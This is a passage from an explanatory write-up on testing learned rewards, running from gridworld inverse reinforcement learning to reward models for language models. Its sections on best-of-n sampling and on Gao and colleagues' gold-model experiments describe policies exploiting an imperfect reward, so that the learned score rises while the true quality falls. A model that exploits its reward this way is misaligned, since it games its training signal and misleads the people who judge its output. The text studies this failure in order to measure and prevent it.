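| 0.55 m | 4.8% | 76% | 34% |

AIRL's recovered reward worked well even when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the target area, so full coverage isn't essential. The reward failed when the targets were further away. In the largest cube, AIRL's original policy succeeded 38% of the time without retraining, so the recovered reward was no more useful there than the policy.

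Coverage is harder to achieve in more dimensions. The original range is 36% as long as the largest one, so it covers 4.8% of the volume in three dimensions and would cover less than 0.1% in seven. Even in the 8-by-8 gridworlds, the demonstrations could not cover every cell. Five demonstrations of five steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 cells, but QVIRL had the dynamics and the prior for all the others.

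### A reward class that contains the truth

In a gridworld, a method can store a separate number for each cell or each step, so it can represent almost any reward. Larger tasks need a formula or a neural network, which may be unable to represent the true reward. The linear reward in Cliffworld failed for this reason even with exact data.

Many methods, including BC-IRL and one version of AIRL, restrict the reward to depend only on the state. This leaves less room for shaping and often helps a reward to transfer. But it rules out some true rewards, such as the cycling reward in the two-cell world, which rewards only the step from A to B. Suppose a learned reward gives a for arriving in A and b for arriving in B. From either cell, choosing B then earns b − a more than choosing A. The optimal policy is therefore to always choose B if b is larger and to always choose A if a is larger, and if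 they are equal, every policy is optimal. No values of a and b make alternating between the cells the only optimal policy, so more data would not help. Under the true reward, an agent that starts in A and always chooses B earns 1, while one that alternates earns 5.26.

If the true reward and the inferred reward are both tables of numbers, the test can't reveal failures that come from representing the reward with a network. In a larger task with a known reward, the researcher can fit the chosen network directly to the true reward and train a policy on the result. If that policy also fails, the demonstrations aren't the problem, although the cause could be either the network's form or how it was trained.

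### Weak optimisation pressure

A gridworld with 64 cells has few places where a recovered reward can be wrongly high, although an exact planner optimizes that reward fully and will find any that exist. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers, and the harder training searches among them, the more likely it is to find one whose reward is too high.

*Best-of-n sampling* lets an experimenter vary the optimization pressure by changing n. The model writes n answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest recovered reward. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest recovered reward. With n = 4, the chance of drawing at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.4%. With n = 1,000, it is 63%. The recovered reward is equally wrong in both cases, but a test with four answers would almost always miss the error. This is an example of the more general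 error-regret mismatch described by Fluri and colleagues.

The usual measure of optimisation pressure is the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. A claim that a recovered reward works should therefore include how much optimisation it still worked under.

### How to keep a known reward in larger tasks

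Yu and colleagues point out that research environments usually come with a predefined reward. PointMaze, Reacher and Lunar Lander therefore provide a true reward without a list of states, so a researcher can still measure true return and estimate the distance between two rewards.

Language models have no such built-in reward for a good answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against these smaller models and measured both scores. As optimisation increased, the gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Beigi and colleagues used the same idea in their retraining experiment.

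A gold model makes regret measurable at a scale where nobody could write the true reward by hand. It also restores some of the gridworld's advantages, because the judge follows a known rule and the reward being recovered is a neural network much like the one trained to recover it. Human judgements may have a quite different form. Under strong optimization pressure, a policy may also produce text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, where a high gold score may no longer be a good measure of writing quality.

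### Whether benchmark scores predict trained behaviour

Most developers choose a reward model for training using benchmarks rather than a gold model. These benchmarks contain fixed sets of answers with the better ones labeled. They measure comparison accuracy, so they too can miss errors on answers that appear only during training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly than most earlier work. It has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user questions that had not appeared in other tests, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already seen them.

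Benchmark scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, which is perhaps unsurprising because choosing one answer out of four is itself a small case of best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues describe the scores as a helpful signal, but picking the highest-scoring reward model didn't ensure a good result. Performance could fall considerably when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. The benchmark tests only the reward model, so its scores can't reflect how well that model works with a particular policy.

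*R-Align* (2026) gives a more dramatic example with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. It used each one to train a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also improved on separate tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

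One pair of reward models is enough to disprove the claim that similar benchmark scores guarantee similar training results, but not to show how often models with similar scores give different results. The names also suggest a possible cause, since the reward model that worked belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the policy.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a larger comparison, in which 17 reward models were each used to train the same starting model. The reward models' scores on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while their scores on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

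These figures correspond to correlations below about 0.32 and above 0.77. With only 17 models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and a measured 0.8 is compatible with one from about 0.5 to 0.9. CARE probably does predict performance on these tasks, but M-RewardBench may predict it better than its low correlation suggests.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores correlate better than other benchmarks' with the results of both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In both papers, the benchmark that predicted best was the researchers' own, designed for the kind of task they then tested. This is a good reason to choose a benchmark close to the intended use, but a new task, a new policy or longer training could change the correlation. Applying these results to another setting therefore requires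 an assumption about what carries over, as it does with gridworld results.

### The case for small environments

Full-scale tests have problems of their own. If a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, the cause might be the data, the reward model, the training algorithm or a bug. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, compare small environments to unit tests in software, which check one part of a program at a time. They proposed that each task should test one ability, be as simple as possible, and belong to a set that covers many abilities. Some of their tasks are:

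| Task | What the agent faces | What failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A safe route to a reward of 1, or a shortcut with an even chance of −100 | The method assumes that a demonstrator controls chance events |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, and the agent can end the episode | A built-in preference for long or short episodes |
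| Branching | Ten choices in a row between two options, with one correct sequence | Poor exploration |
| NoisyObs | A small grid, with 20 random numbers added to the agent's coordinates | Confusion by irrelevant information |
| InitShift | The agent starts on a branch that the demonstrator never visited | Reliance on demonstrations that don't cover the agent's situation |

Small tasks allow exact answers. In RiskyPath, the shortcut averages (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5, so it is clearly the worse route. Small tasks also run quickly enough to repeat many times. Freire and colleagues ran 15 seeds for each algorithm and task in their main comparison.

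Tests in small environments revealed faults that a realistic benchmark could easily hide. Two implementations of GAIL, an adversarial imitation method related to AIRL, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. They prolonged episodes whether or not this helped, while a third implementation did the opposite. On a robot task where falling over ends the episode, the first two would have an unearned advantage. On a curve-tracing task, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random.

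Preference comparison did badly on Branching, where only one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences earns a reward. It can learn from that sequence only after its policy has found it. The researchers suspected that the policy stopped exploring too early. Of the three changes they tried, taking random actions 10% of the time gave the most stable results across all the tasks. A bonus for unfamiliar situations helped on Branching but hurt performance on two tasks with many possible states, probably because the agent explored too much. These effects would have been hard to separate in a single large task.

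A failure in a small environment is often more informative than a success. If a method fails on RiskyPath, we have little reason to trust it in a larger task with the same kind of risk. But this assumes that the larger task contains the same difficulty and nothing that compensates for it. In one experiment on NoisyObs, preference comparison earned a higher average return with 50 irrelevant numbers than with 5, so the smallest version of the task wasn't the easiest. The extra noise probably kept the policy exploring, but with 500 irrelevant numbers the method did worse again.

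Some failures are also due to the data, not the method. In InitShift, no method that relies on the demonstrations could determine which way to go, but preference comparison can succeed because it collects preferences about the relevant outcomes.

Testing a method on a family of random environments avoids the risk that it happens to suit one hand-made grid. If a method succeeds on 100 independently generated grids, its failure rate in that family is probably below 3%, but this estimate doesn't apply to environments outside the family. In Bajgar and colleagues' random gridworlds, every grid had 64 cells, five actions and a 10% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one. The rewards of neighbouring cells were independent, whereas in many real tasks similar situations have similar rewards.

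Varying the conditions in a gridworld gives better evidence about larger tasks than adding more grids of the same kind. A researcher can keep the true reward and change one condition at a time, such as replacing the exact planner with a learned one, as Shah and colleagues did, or replacing known transition probabilities with sampled transitions. The researcher can also vary grid size. If regret stays low from 5-by-5 to 50-by-50 grids under the conditions of the larger task, the case for transfer is much stronger. If regret rises steadily with grid size, the researcher has found a limit before running the larger experiment.
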